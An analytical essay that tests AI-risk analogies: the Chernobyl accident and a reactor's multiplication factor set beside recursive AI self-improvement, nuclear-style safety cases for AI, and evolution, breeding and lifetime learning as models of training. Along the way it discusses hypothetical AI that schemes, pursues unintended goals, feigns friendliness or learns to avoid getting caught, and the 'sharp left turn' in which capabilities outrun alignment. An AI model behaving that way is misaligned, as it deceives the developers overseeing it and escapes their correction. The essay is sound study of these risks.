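- **25 April, 14:00.** The staff shut off the emergency cooling system for the test. They then ran the reactor for about 11 hours at half power with the system off, which was not part of the plan.
- **26 April, 00:28.** While the operators were changing from one control system to another, the power plunged to 30 megawatts of heat. They got it back to only 200 megawatts, although the test called for 700. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they withdrew almost all the control rods to make up for it.
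- **By 01:00.** The rods still in the core amounted to less than the required minimum. All eight main pumps were soon running, and the water entering the core was close to boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a great deal of steam.
- **01:23:04.** The operators shut off the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam, and *k* began to rise.
- **Less than a minute later.** Somebody triggered the emergency shutdown, which sent the rods into the core. Below the absorbing part of each rod was a length of graphite. As the rods started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised *k* there.

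The power surged and burst the tubes that held the fuel. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two broken tubes, but more broke, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore the remaining tubes apart. The advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive, but said nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

#### Design and operators

In 1986 Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on an unlikely series of violations by the operators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers found this plausible. By 1992 the advisers had learned that several of these actions weren't violations. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had the power to approve shutting off the emergency cooling, and had approved it. The plant's procedures required the staff to block one of the automatic shutdown signals at low power.

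The operators did make serious mistakes. They broke the rule about the minimum number of rods, and they changed the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. But they didn't know how much the rule mattered. They thought it was there to help them keep the power even across the core. The computer that calculated the margin was also 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The designers had known about the problem with the rods since 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered it. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but never made them.

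So the lesson someone could draw from Chernobyl depended on when they drew it. In 1987 a careful writer might have concluded that dangerous machines need more obedient operators. Five years later they would have put more weight on the reactor's design and on the institutions that ignored its flaws. An analogy's claim about its source can fail the six questions even when it matches the official account at the time.

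The revised account also complicates the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from Fermi's reactor in Chicago. Fermi had no inspectors, containment building or rulebook, and they write that disaster "was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater". They accept that he could have been wrong, and mention the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, which was far more powerful than its designers had predicted because a form of lithium they thought inert was not. But in the Chernobyl case, somebody understood the crucial flaw three years before the accident, and the operators didn't get that knowledge in a form they could use. The advisers thought an independent safety review would surely have exposed the design faults. Organisations need reviews, rulebooks and training to pass on what one person understands to everyone who needs it.

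#### Reactors that limit themselves

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a type few countries use. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives this as one reason to avoid drawing broad conclusions about the safety of nuclear power from the accident.

In TRIGA research reactors, which date from 1958, power can rise as fast as it did at Chernobyl and the margin is just as narrow, but a rise in power lowers *k*, whereas at Chernobyl it raised *k*. Operators can deliberately fire a control rod out of a TRIGA core and take it past prompt criticality. The surge in power heats the fuel, which lowers *k* so quickly that the surge ends within a fraction of a second, before anyone has time to act.

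A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI gives another example. The hot plasma in a fusion machine would break up within milliseconds if left alone, but fast automatic controls hold it in place. The commenter argued that very fast control can make up for poor prediction. For AI, this would mean using machines to monitor machines, which helps only if the monitors are reliable.

Speed and self-amplification alone therefore don't make a process uncontrollable. A process becomes very hard to control when its growth also creates conditions for faster growth and nothing automatic stops it. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that AI is such a process, which they can't do from reactor physics.

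The fourth curse, complications, is vaguer. One critic in *IABIED Book Review* replies that a rocket fails at once if someone swaps a fuel tank for a fin, whereas a language model often works nearly as well after two neighbouring layers are swapped. This shows that such models tolerate some kinds of damage, but not that people can predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which the operators at Chernobyl could not do for their reactor.

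### What would play the part of *k* in AI?

Suppose that a company improves its AI, and its researchers use the better AI to find further improvements. A natural counterpart of *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement brings about in this way. If human researchers contribute one unit from outside, the total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1

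With a *k* of 0.5, the feedback doubles what the researchers achieve, and with a *k* of 0.9, it multiplies their output by ten. In both cases, progress would stop if the researchers stopped working. With a *k* above 1, progress would feed itself until something lowered *k*, such as a shortage of chips or easy ideas.

How quickly this happened would again depend on the length of a generation. If *k* were 1.1, the size of each improvement would double about every seven rounds. That doubling would take more than three and a half years if a round took six months, but only about seven weeks if a round took a week. Building data centres and training large models take a long time, and could slow AI development much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor. These slow steps set the pace if the process can't sustain itself on quick ones alone, such as writing better code. But AI companies are trying to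 shorten these delays, whereas the delay in uranium is a fixed physical property.

*Don't Worry*, an essay on old fears that a nuclear reaction might spread through the whole Earth, compares AI that is supposedly too unreliable to improve itself to a chain reaction that runs down. Uranium in the ground doesn't normally sustain a reaction, but engineers can slow the neutrons or change the fuel until it does. The essay argues that a process running down today is weak evidence that it will still run down after people have worked hard to sustain it. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a runaway is impossible, but it gives no reason to think one is close.

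#### Measuring the feedback

An AI company could try to track the feedback by recording how much of its research its own AI does or how fast its models improve.

Neither the AI's share of the work nor the speed of progress would measure *k*. The AI's share describes who does the research, but not how much faster the next model improves as a result. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rose quickly enough, *k* could be below 1 even with an AI doing all of the work. The speed of progress could reflect more computing power, better data and new human ideas as well as help from AI.

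Even a large acceleration wouldn't require a self-sustaining loop. If feedback alone made progress five times as fast as people could manage without it, *k* would be only 0.8 by the formula above. A large acceleration would still deserve attention, because each small increase in *k* adds more as *k* approaches 1.

Physicists measured *k* before it reached 1. When an outside source feeds neutrons into a pile too small to sustain a reaction, the number of neutrons in the pile levels off at a value proportional to 1 / (1 − *k*). Fermi's team tracked this number as the pile grew and worked out in advance which layer would bring *k* to 1. A similar test for AI would give comparable research teams the same computing power but older or newer models, and measure how much faster the teams with newer models produced improvements. Repeating the test over several generations of models might show whether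 the AI equivalent of *k* was rising.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are "very, very far" from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. That is a reason for companies to try to measure the feedback before relying on their ability to control it, but it doesn't establish that the margin in AI is narrow. The 0.65% margin in a reactor comes from the physics of uranium, and nobody has identified anything in AI that sets a margin of a particular size.

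In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, also in the supplement, the two authors caution that analogies "only apply in narrow ways". They expect some things to be easier than with a reactor, because people who fully understood AI could choose much about how it thinks, while nobody can choose the laws of physics. They expect other things to be harder, because a nuclear weapon can't copy itself, improve itself or make plans. They also think humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, whereas other people can learn from a reactor accident.

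### The safety case

The nuclear industry can also lend AI developers a method. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl, part of one might have looked like this:

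- **Claim:** operators can quickly shut the reactor down from any state that the rules allow.
- **Argument:** the rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them always lowers *k*, and they go in faster than the power can rise.
- **Evidence:** measurements of *k* and of insertion times, starting from every permitted arrangement of the rods.

The argument was false, and anyone required to supply evidence for it would have had a good chance of discovering that. The measurements at Ignalina contradicted the first half of the argument, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

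Safety cases spread largely in response to disasters. Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants in writing to government inspectors. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case, and regulations in 1992 did so. British railways had to produce safety cases from 1994.

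Safety cases don't always work. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for 30 years.

#### Arguing from a similar system

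The Nimrod safety case based a new judgement on past experience. Safety cases often do this more openly, by comparing a new system with one that people already accept. Lee and colleagues include comparative arguments in their classification of AI safety cases, and list analogy among the kinds of reasoning that connect evidence to a claim. They also identify a problem with using such arguments for AI. Developers often have no correct answer to test a system against, so they argue that it is no worse than an existing baseline, but that baseline is often a human process or an automated system that nobody ever formally certified.

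When a new reactor is a close copy of one that has passed a full assessment, engineers can list the differences and examine each of them. But an AI that is merely no worse than an unexamined baseline may share all the baseline's unknown faults. Small increases in risk can also compound. If a developer accepts each new model because it is at most 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten models could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original risk.

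Similar systems can provide warnings as well as reassurance. An accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975 had, like the discovery at Ignalina, exposed weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused that accident. A safety case that argues from a similar system should have to include that system's failures and near misses.

#### Starting with the hazards

Engineers in safety-critical industries normally begin by listing hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident, even if no accident has happened yet. By this definition, the graphite on Chernobyl's rods was a hazard for as long as the reactor ran. It is better to design a hazard out, as the makers of TRIGA fuel did, than to manage it, and the paper argues that AI developers give too little attention to designing hazards out.

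A safety case for AI can also start from a single danger. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used such a case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* to try out a method for checking that decision-makers understand safety cases. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They examined the danger of scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, because Google DeepMind had already published a possible safety case for it. Lee and colleagues describe another template that covers only whether a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks.

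It is reasonable for research to concentrate on one danger, and a good case about scheming is worth having. But that case can't show that the robots are safe, because ordinary bugs in the code could injure someone too. A company that began by listing the ways its robots could hurt people would have to consider both scheming and bugs.

#### Where the method fits AI badly

Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases from nuclear engineering and aviation don't transfer easily to AI. Those industries build systems to detailed specifications, know most of the ways the systems can fail, and keep the design fixed after approval. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The model's behaviour also varies with the instructions and tools people give it, and it may change without notice to companies that have built products on it. Lee and colleagues recommend updating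 the safety case throughout the system's life.

AI also lacks some of the institutions that nuclear power has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which points to the long history of system safety in reactor control, reports that safety audits of whole AI systems and organisations are still uncommon. It also notes that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed the frameworks' thresholds. The Soviet Union similarly approved the RBMK reactor even though its design didn't meet many Soviet safety standards.

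Full compliance may not be enough either. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It concludes that an organisation can complete every step of a safety process and still produce a catastrophe. This comparison is itself an analogy between organisations. The three examples are enough to show that a finished safety case doesn't prove a system safe, but they can't show how often safety processes fail, since they were chosen because they were disasters.

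Barrett and colleagues worry that the documents may no longer reflect anyone's understanding, especially as companies hurry and use AI to write them. They propose that the person who approves a system should also have to explain the argument for its safety, predict how it would change in different circumstances, and record which parts of it they don't understand. They showed that such tests could be written, but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

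### Borrowing a conclusion and borrowing a procedure

The book argues from the comparison with reactors that AI will be very hard to control. This follows only if AI shares three features of the reactor mechanism: a multiplication factor *k* that can exceed 1, generations too short for people to respond, and growth that makes further growth easier. Nobody has yet shown that AI has all three.

A safety case for an AI system borrows a procedure from nuclear engineering, in which people write down a claim, say why it should be true and look for evidence against it. This can be useful even if AI systems don't behave like reactors, so it requires less similarity between the two than borrowing a conclusion does. The procedure also makes people gather evidence about the AI system, whereas a borrowed conclusion rests on evidence about reactors.

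Using safety cases for AI still depends on an analogy, because they work in the nuclear industry for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. They need people who can find the hazards, a system that stays the same long enough to examine, and a reviewer with the power to refuse approval. AI developers can give outside reviewers that power, and they can partly deal with changes to the model by repeating the assessment after each one. Finding the hazards is harder when nobody knows what a new model will be able to do. A developer who can't complete the safety case for that reason should report the gap and limit how people use the system, rather than fill the gap with a comparison to an earlier model.

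## Comparing mechanisms: evolution, breeding and lifetime learning

Training an AI is more like natural selection than like a chain reaction. Natural selection and gradient descent both build something complicated out of many small changes, and both work even if nobody understands the result. Natural selection has also produced general intelligence at least once, in humans.

Writers draw two arguments from this history. One is about what people want, and the other is about how quickly human abilities grew.

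### The argument from contraception

A heritable trait becomes more common if its carriers leave more descendants than others do. Biologists measure this success by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring and the extra offspring it helps its relatives to have. Over millions of years, selection gave our ancestors appetites for food, sex and company, which usually led to more descendants. It didn't give them a desire for genetic fitness, a concept nobody had until the twentieth century. Once people had contraception, many used it to have sex without having children.

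If gradient descent works as evolution did, a system that developers reward for X may come to pursue a goal that only correlated with X during training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate this problem, called inner misalignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

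The weaker of the argument's two conclusions is that training for X need not produce a system that wants X. A contributor to the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says that this was the analogy's original purpose, because the claim is obviously true but people don't always accept it without an example. One example is enough, and it doesn't have to come from biology. A comment in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) points out that a system trained with a reward need not have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is.

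The strong conclusion is that training an AI for X will probably produce a system that wants something else, with disastrous results. The single example of natural selection can't establish this unless AI training shares whatever caused evolved organisms to want things other than what they were selected for.

### The sharp left turn

Soares makes the other argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some team will eventually build an AI whose skills carry over far beyond its training, so that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats. Humans did something similar when they reached the Moon, since natural selection had never selected them for rocket engineering. Soares calls this change in the AI a "sharp left turn", and he expects that its alignment will not carry over with its abilities. The methods that kept a weaker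 system obedient would stop working at about the same time.

Some people answer that progress will be gradual enough for others to react. Soares replies that there is only one real example of intelligence developing, and in that example the rate of progress changed sharply. Birds held the records for flight speed and altitude for a very long time before people built machines that easily beat them.

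Soares's reason for expecting a system's abilities to improve without its alignment keeping up doesn't depend on the evolution analogy, though. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training on almost anything pulls a system towards competence. Soares sees no comparable pull towards any particular goal. A system with false beliefs about physics will keep making mistakes that expose them, while a system with the wrong goal may do very well. This is a serious argument, but developers do give feedback on behaviour, so it applies mainly where they can't see what the system is doing or can't tell whether its behaviour is good.

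### Genomes and parameters

Anyone who makes either argument has to say which part of AI development corresponds to natural selection. Soares says it is gradient descent, as does Buckman in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Buckman compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given without any change to its parameters. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope instead compares gradient descent to the learning a brain does during one life, and natural selection to developers' search for good network designs and settings.

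Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection differ a good deal. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they point out that natural selection has to pass everything it builds through a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four, which makes 2 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750,000,000 bytes

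The genome's 750 megabytes, much of which is repetitive, have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

This difference can support either side. Critics of the analogy argue that no gene could have encoded an idea as abstract as genetic fitness, so it is unsurprising that people aren't born wanting it, whereas a language model can already explain genetic fitness and describe what its developers want from it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, against these critics, that our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly, and that because a small genome could not encode full instructions for faking it, the simplest solution was to make people who really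 were friendly. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it doesn't need to make a model really friendly for the model to seem so.

The critics seem right that gradient descent could give a system a goal that natural selection couldn't have given an animal. Yudkowsky and Soares also seem right that it could produce the right behaviour without the goal, since a system can predict what a friendly person will say without being friendly. Which of these happens depends on the training and can't be determined from the size of the genome.

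### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Pope argues that human abilities leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those slightly. Humans also pass on part of what they learn through culture, which makes a huge difference because brains learn much faster than gene pools change.

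Pope estimates how much faster. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Natural selection makes one update per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still gets the equivalent of about 120,000 updates in the same time. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. He thinks this estimate is conservative, because a single update in a brain probably gathers more information than a single round of selection.

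On this account, human brains had long been fast learners and didn't suddenly become much better. People then found a way to pass on what they learned, which had previously been lost when they died. An AI company has no similar waste to eliminate, because it puts most of its computing power into one long training run instead of dividing it among millions of short runs and deleting the results.

Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but each one uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together used about 11% as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Even if developers could reuse all of that work perfectly, they would gain very little compared with a factor of 100,000.

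Pope says that a developer who wanted to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism would have to deliberately create an inner learning process whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thinks this would be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about performance. One two-level training method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

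Pope imagines a car maker called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode. Other manufacturers worry until they find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fit landmines as hubcaps. The manufacturers can then infer nothing about their own cars from the explosions. Pope says that people should likewise leave evolution out of forecasts about AI, even as an illustration, if they understand what caused the human leap and AI development lacks that cause.

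The principle is sound, and much like Bartha's rule about critical differences. But everyone in the story can see the landmines, while in the case of evolution people dispute whether Pope has found the cause and whether AI development lacks it.

### Replies to Pope

Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up abruptly if AI does AI research or seeks out new training data for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (October 2023) objects that both of these closely resemble the mechanism Pope describes in humans. An AI that improves the training of its successors is doing what people do when they work out better ways to teach. This is already happening, as AI companies now use their own models heavily in research.

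Pope had argued that neither route would release anything like a hundred-thousandfold speed-up. Mowshowitz asks why not, if many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's job at a computer's pace. He adds that the change would be sharp enough by historical standards even if it took years. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries, and the information age for decades. These shortening periods suggest acceleration, but some of it may come from how people chose the periods, since they divide the recent past more finely than the distant past.

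Mowshowitz also asks why the inner process would need a billion times as much optimisation, when it would only need to outperform whatever is supposed to control it. Pope later answered that he meant his list to cover only left turns with the same cause as the human one, not every way AI could go wrong. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but less reassuring than it first sounds.

#### Whether the human leap is evidence at all

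Mowshowitz's most general argument is that if civilisation had taken millions of years of slow, steady progress, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, anyone who saw this would surely become less worried about AI. Evidence of the opposite should therefore make them at least a little more worried.

Pope's reply turns on two probabilities. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems causes sharp left turns, and let *E* be the human leap. Then:

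odds of *G* after *E* = odds of *G* before × Pr(*E* | *G*) / Pr(*E* | not *G*)

In Pope's view, Soares treats the human leap as nearly certain if *G* is true and nearly impossible if it isn't. If *G* starts at 20% and those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the leap raises *G* to about 83%. Pope thinks the leap was bound to happen either way, because of the bottleneck between generations. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and *G* stays at 20%. Someone who thinks the leap had an even chance of happening without any general cause would raise *G* to 33%.

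Mowshowitz's conclusion follows only if the slow civilisation he imagines could have happened, and Pope regards it as practically impossible. They therefore disagree about how well Pope's explanation accounts for human history.

#### How well anyone understands culture

Pope's biological account also has problems. Other animals pass on things besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of the neurons in some regions of a monkey's cortex fire both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do the same, which may give it a rich way to learn by imitation. If any species that could pass on its learning stood to gain so much, it is odd that monkeys didn't make those gains.

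The arithmetic makes this problem worse. If culture matches genes when a species passes on one part in 1.2 billion of what its members learn, then chimpanzees, which learn to use tools by watching others, should have made rapid gains through culture long ago, as humans did.

A supporter of Pope could answer that chimpanzees pass on skills without improving them, so nothing accumulates. In a simple model of accumulation, each generation discovers one unit of knowledge, and a fraction *r* of the existing stock survives each handover. The sum is the same as for AI that improves AI, with *r* in place of *k*, so the stock levels off at 1 / (1 − *r*). Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that level ten times as high, and if nothing is lost, the stock grows without limit. The accuracy of the handover matters much more than the number of updates in a lifetime, which dominates Pope's estimate.

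Under this model, accumulation can still explain the human leap, but Pope's argument is somewhat weaker, because a small, gradual improvement in *r* can change the result abruptly. Fire, symbolic language and large-scale cooperation may each have mattered more than the capacity to pass on learning, and Homo sapiens existed for some 300,000 years before farming began. Pope's conclusion depends on understanding what caused the leap, and nobody understands that well enough to rule out a counterpart in AI development.

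#### Models that reason at length

When Pope wrote his post, a language model usually answered straight away. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning first, and often reward them for correct final answers. A later comment under Pope's post suggests that this training comes close to meeting his three conditions.

Suppose a model writes 50,000 words of reasoning in each attempt and its developers update it after 1,000 attempts. Counting each word as one step, the model takes 50 million steps of reasoning for every update to its parameters. That is well short of a billion, but the process has two levels, and most of the activity happens on the inner one.

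Another commenter replied that two differences remain. Developers can reward or penalise the content of a model's reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot encode an animal's experiences in its genes. A model also starts each attempt with everything it has already learned, including much about human values, while a baby starts with almost nothing.

The first of these differences exists only if developers use it, and training that rewards only final answers does not use it. The comparison also depends on what happens to a model's reasoning after each attempt. If the reasoning disappears, there is no counterpart to culture. If models keep notes that later models read, or write the data that trains their successors, part of each attempt survives, and the comparison with human evolution fits better than it did in 2023.

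### Different training runs

Pope also rejects the argument from contraception. People who use it often describe humans as having been trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one, where they misbehave. Pope points out that brains keep learning throughout life. Nobody alive today learned in the ancestral environment, so ancestral and modern humans are like two training runs of the same design on different data. The two runs could easily produce systems with different habits, but that wouldn't show that a finished system changes when its circumstances do.

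Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting, because if Pope is right, a system's aims depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, and developers keep changing both.

Pope's description also fits some desires better than others. A love of opera comes mostly from a person's own experiences, while the pleasure of sugar and sex depends much more on inherited circuits. Those circuits evolved long ago and now operate in a world with sweet shops and contraceptives, so it is fair to describe them as trained in one environment and used in another.

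However, natural selection shapes only a brain's starting point and its reward signals. The equivalent in AI would be to choose a network's architecture and training settings, let it learn from whatever it came across, and hope it ended up with the right goals, which no AI company does. This is probably the best reason to doubt the strong version of the argument from contraception, since natural selection failed at the stage of lifetime learning, where developers do much more.

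In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope makes a related point about ice cream, another of Yudkowsky's examples. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection couldn't act against a craving for it. Developers, by contrast, can penalise a model when they see it pursuing the wrong thing. But they have to notice it first, and even then a penalty may only teach the model to avoid getting caught, as in Cotra's example of the cheating programmer.

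### Selective breeding

If the trouble with natural selection is that nobody was steering, a process that somebody does steer should be a better comparison. The main candidates differ in what they adjust, how often, and who controls the rewards:

| Process | What it changes | How often | What decides the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | genes | once a generation | survival and reproduction |
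| Selective breeding | genes | once a generation | the breeder's choices |
| Learning in one lifetime | connections in the brain | continually | mostly inherited circuits |
| Gradient descent | every parameter | after each batch of examples | the developers' choices |

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) proposed breeding as an analogy for this reason. Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably stay that way across the current range of human ability. If the smartest of these humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks the traits might hold far beyond that range. In the same post, he says that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he thinks the comparison with breeding leads to a much more tentative conclusion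 than the one with natural selection.

Dogs, for example, have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and seeing a human face gives them a strong oxytocin response. Human Progress attributes their friendliness to breeders who ruthlessly selected against aggression, and argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, connects this claim with the fear that a superior intelligence would want to dominate us. That fear seems natural for aliens, which would have evolved by natural selection, but it needs a separate argument for an intelligence with a different origin.

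Breeding can also produce traits that the breeder didn't want. Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) gives two examples. When experimenters selected insects for living in small groups, they got insects that ate one another's larvae instead of insects that bred less. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. In both cases, the breeders selected for what they measured, and the simplest way to score well was one they hadn't thought of.

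The geneticist William Muir corrected such a mistake in the 1990s. He selected whole cages of hens by their joint output, so that bullying no longer gave a hen an advantage, and far fewer birds died. But he could see the injured hens, and the correction would have been harder if the animals had learned to behave well only during inspections.

A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, raised a similar objection using tigers. A tiger is bright orange because deer can't tell orange from green. Deer shaped only the aspects of the tiger's coat that they can see. Developers may likewise shape only the aspects of an AI that they measure. An AI could also vary in many more ways than a dog, which was bred from wolves with familiar instincts.

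Critics answered that gradient descent is biased towards simple patterns, so neural networks don't settle on just any pattern that passes the tests. That is a good answer to the suggestion that a network could turn out almost any way in the respects that weren't tested. But the simplest pattern that fits the training may still not be the one developers want, as happened with the insects and the hens.

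Comparing AI training to breeding rather than natural selection therefore weakens the prediction of failure, but there is still reason for concern because success depends on developers measuring the right things. The breeding analogy also provides little evidence about extreme intelligence. Nobody has bred a dog that could outwit its owner, and a dog that intelligent might prefer to replace us with owners who played with it all day.

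### A person's lifetime

Pope prefers an analogy with the learning that a person does within one lifetime. A brain adjusts a large network a little at a time, by predicting what will happen next and by repeating what was rewarding, and much of its data is language. Developers train language models in a broadly similar way. Pope claims only that this match is far better than the match with evolution, not that it is close.

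In the analogy with lifetime learning, inherited reward circuits correspond to the training signal, and a person's values to the AI's goals. People usually grow up to care about particular friends, places and projects that were rewarding along the way, rather than about stimulating those circuits as much as possible. The weak conclusion still holds, because the values differ from the reward. But they aren't arbitrary, and someone who knew the person's upbringing could have guessed many of them. In *The Standard Analogy*, one character argues that the same is true of the species, since aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun.

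Parents can't rewrite a child's inherited brain circuits, which can reward bullying, cheating and revenge. Developers have the advantage of being able to choose what to reward. But the children of kind parents turn out well partly because they also inherit circuits that millions of years of social life have tuned towards affection and guilt. Developers don't have such circuits to start from, so if they are critical to turning out well, AI may lack something it needs.

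Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025) tries to reconcile the claim that abilities generalize further than alignment with the opposite claim. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far an AI will act on its own and how closely people will supervise it, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Parents supervise children for years before the children live independently, so a comparison with childhood is reassuring about an AI under close supervision but much less so about one acting on its own.

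The best analogy may also change with the technology. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* includes the suggestion that evolution will fit better than human learning if future systems do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn). Different analogies can also suit different purposes. Lifetime learning seems the best match for how today's models acquire habits, and breeding is the best match for developers' control over rewards.

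### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (October 2023) accepts the analogy with evolution but denies that evolution failed to align humans with reproductive success. There are more than 8 billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so by number of copies, human genes have done over 10,000 times as well as those of a typical great ape. Cannell considers contraception a detail because he measures success by the total number of copies. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to lose interest in reproducing, the fossil record might contain ruins left by other intelligent species that died out. He admits that we could only ask the question on a planet where at least one such species survived.

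His critics reply that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Consider a gene whose carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but which harms the whole population as it spreads. If *p* is the proportion of carriers, then:

offspring per non-carrier = 1 − 0.2 × *p*

offspring per carrier = 1.1 × (1 − 0.2 × *p*)

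The gene spreads at every value of *p*, because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone carries it, each individual leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, so the population shrinks by 12% a generation. The gene has succeeded completely by the standard of relative frequency, even though the species is heading for extinction. By the same standard, a person who could raise six children and chooses to have one is failing, however large the human population is.

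Cannell answers that the choice of measure doesn't affect his argument so long as humans don't count as a failure, but whether they do depends on the measure. Humans are a great success by total numbers, though most of us do badly if the measure is how well each person uses the available opportunities. Natural selection has no intentions we could use to decide which measure is correct. The question is easier for AI because developers do have intentions, and they could compare what a model does with what they wanted it to do.

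Cannell's argument also suggests that an AI could want things its makers never intended and still give them much of what they hoped for, as long as pursuing the first also produced the second. Even for humans, it is uncertain whether pursuing what they want will keep leading them to reproduce. Birth rates in many rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. Cannell expects genes for wanting children to spread in response, but culture may change faster than genes can.

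### Possibility and direct evidence

By January 2026, some critics thought the argument from human evolution should no longer be used. They accepted that evolution shows a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. But they thought it showed nothing more, and that there was by then much better evidence about everything else.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the next war can reasonably start from the average death toll of all past wars. Once that war is under way, reports from the front are so much more informative that the average hardly matters. Similarly, people who wondered twenty years ago whether trained machines would do what their makers wanted had little to go on except broad comparisons. Researchers can now train a model, change its circumstances and see how it behaves, as they do in experiments on misgeneralisation.

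The critics also rejected the request for a better analogy. They said that if nothing familiar is enough like AI, people should learn about AI directly, just as they would have to learn how objects move in space without relying on how objects move in air.

Soares had anticipated some of this in 2022. He wrote that success in teaching models to answer moral questions was not much evidence either way, because he expected weak systems to look better and better on such tests before the sharp left turn. He said that he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn. He conceded that, inconveniently, most sceptics of his view would stay sceptical until it was too late.

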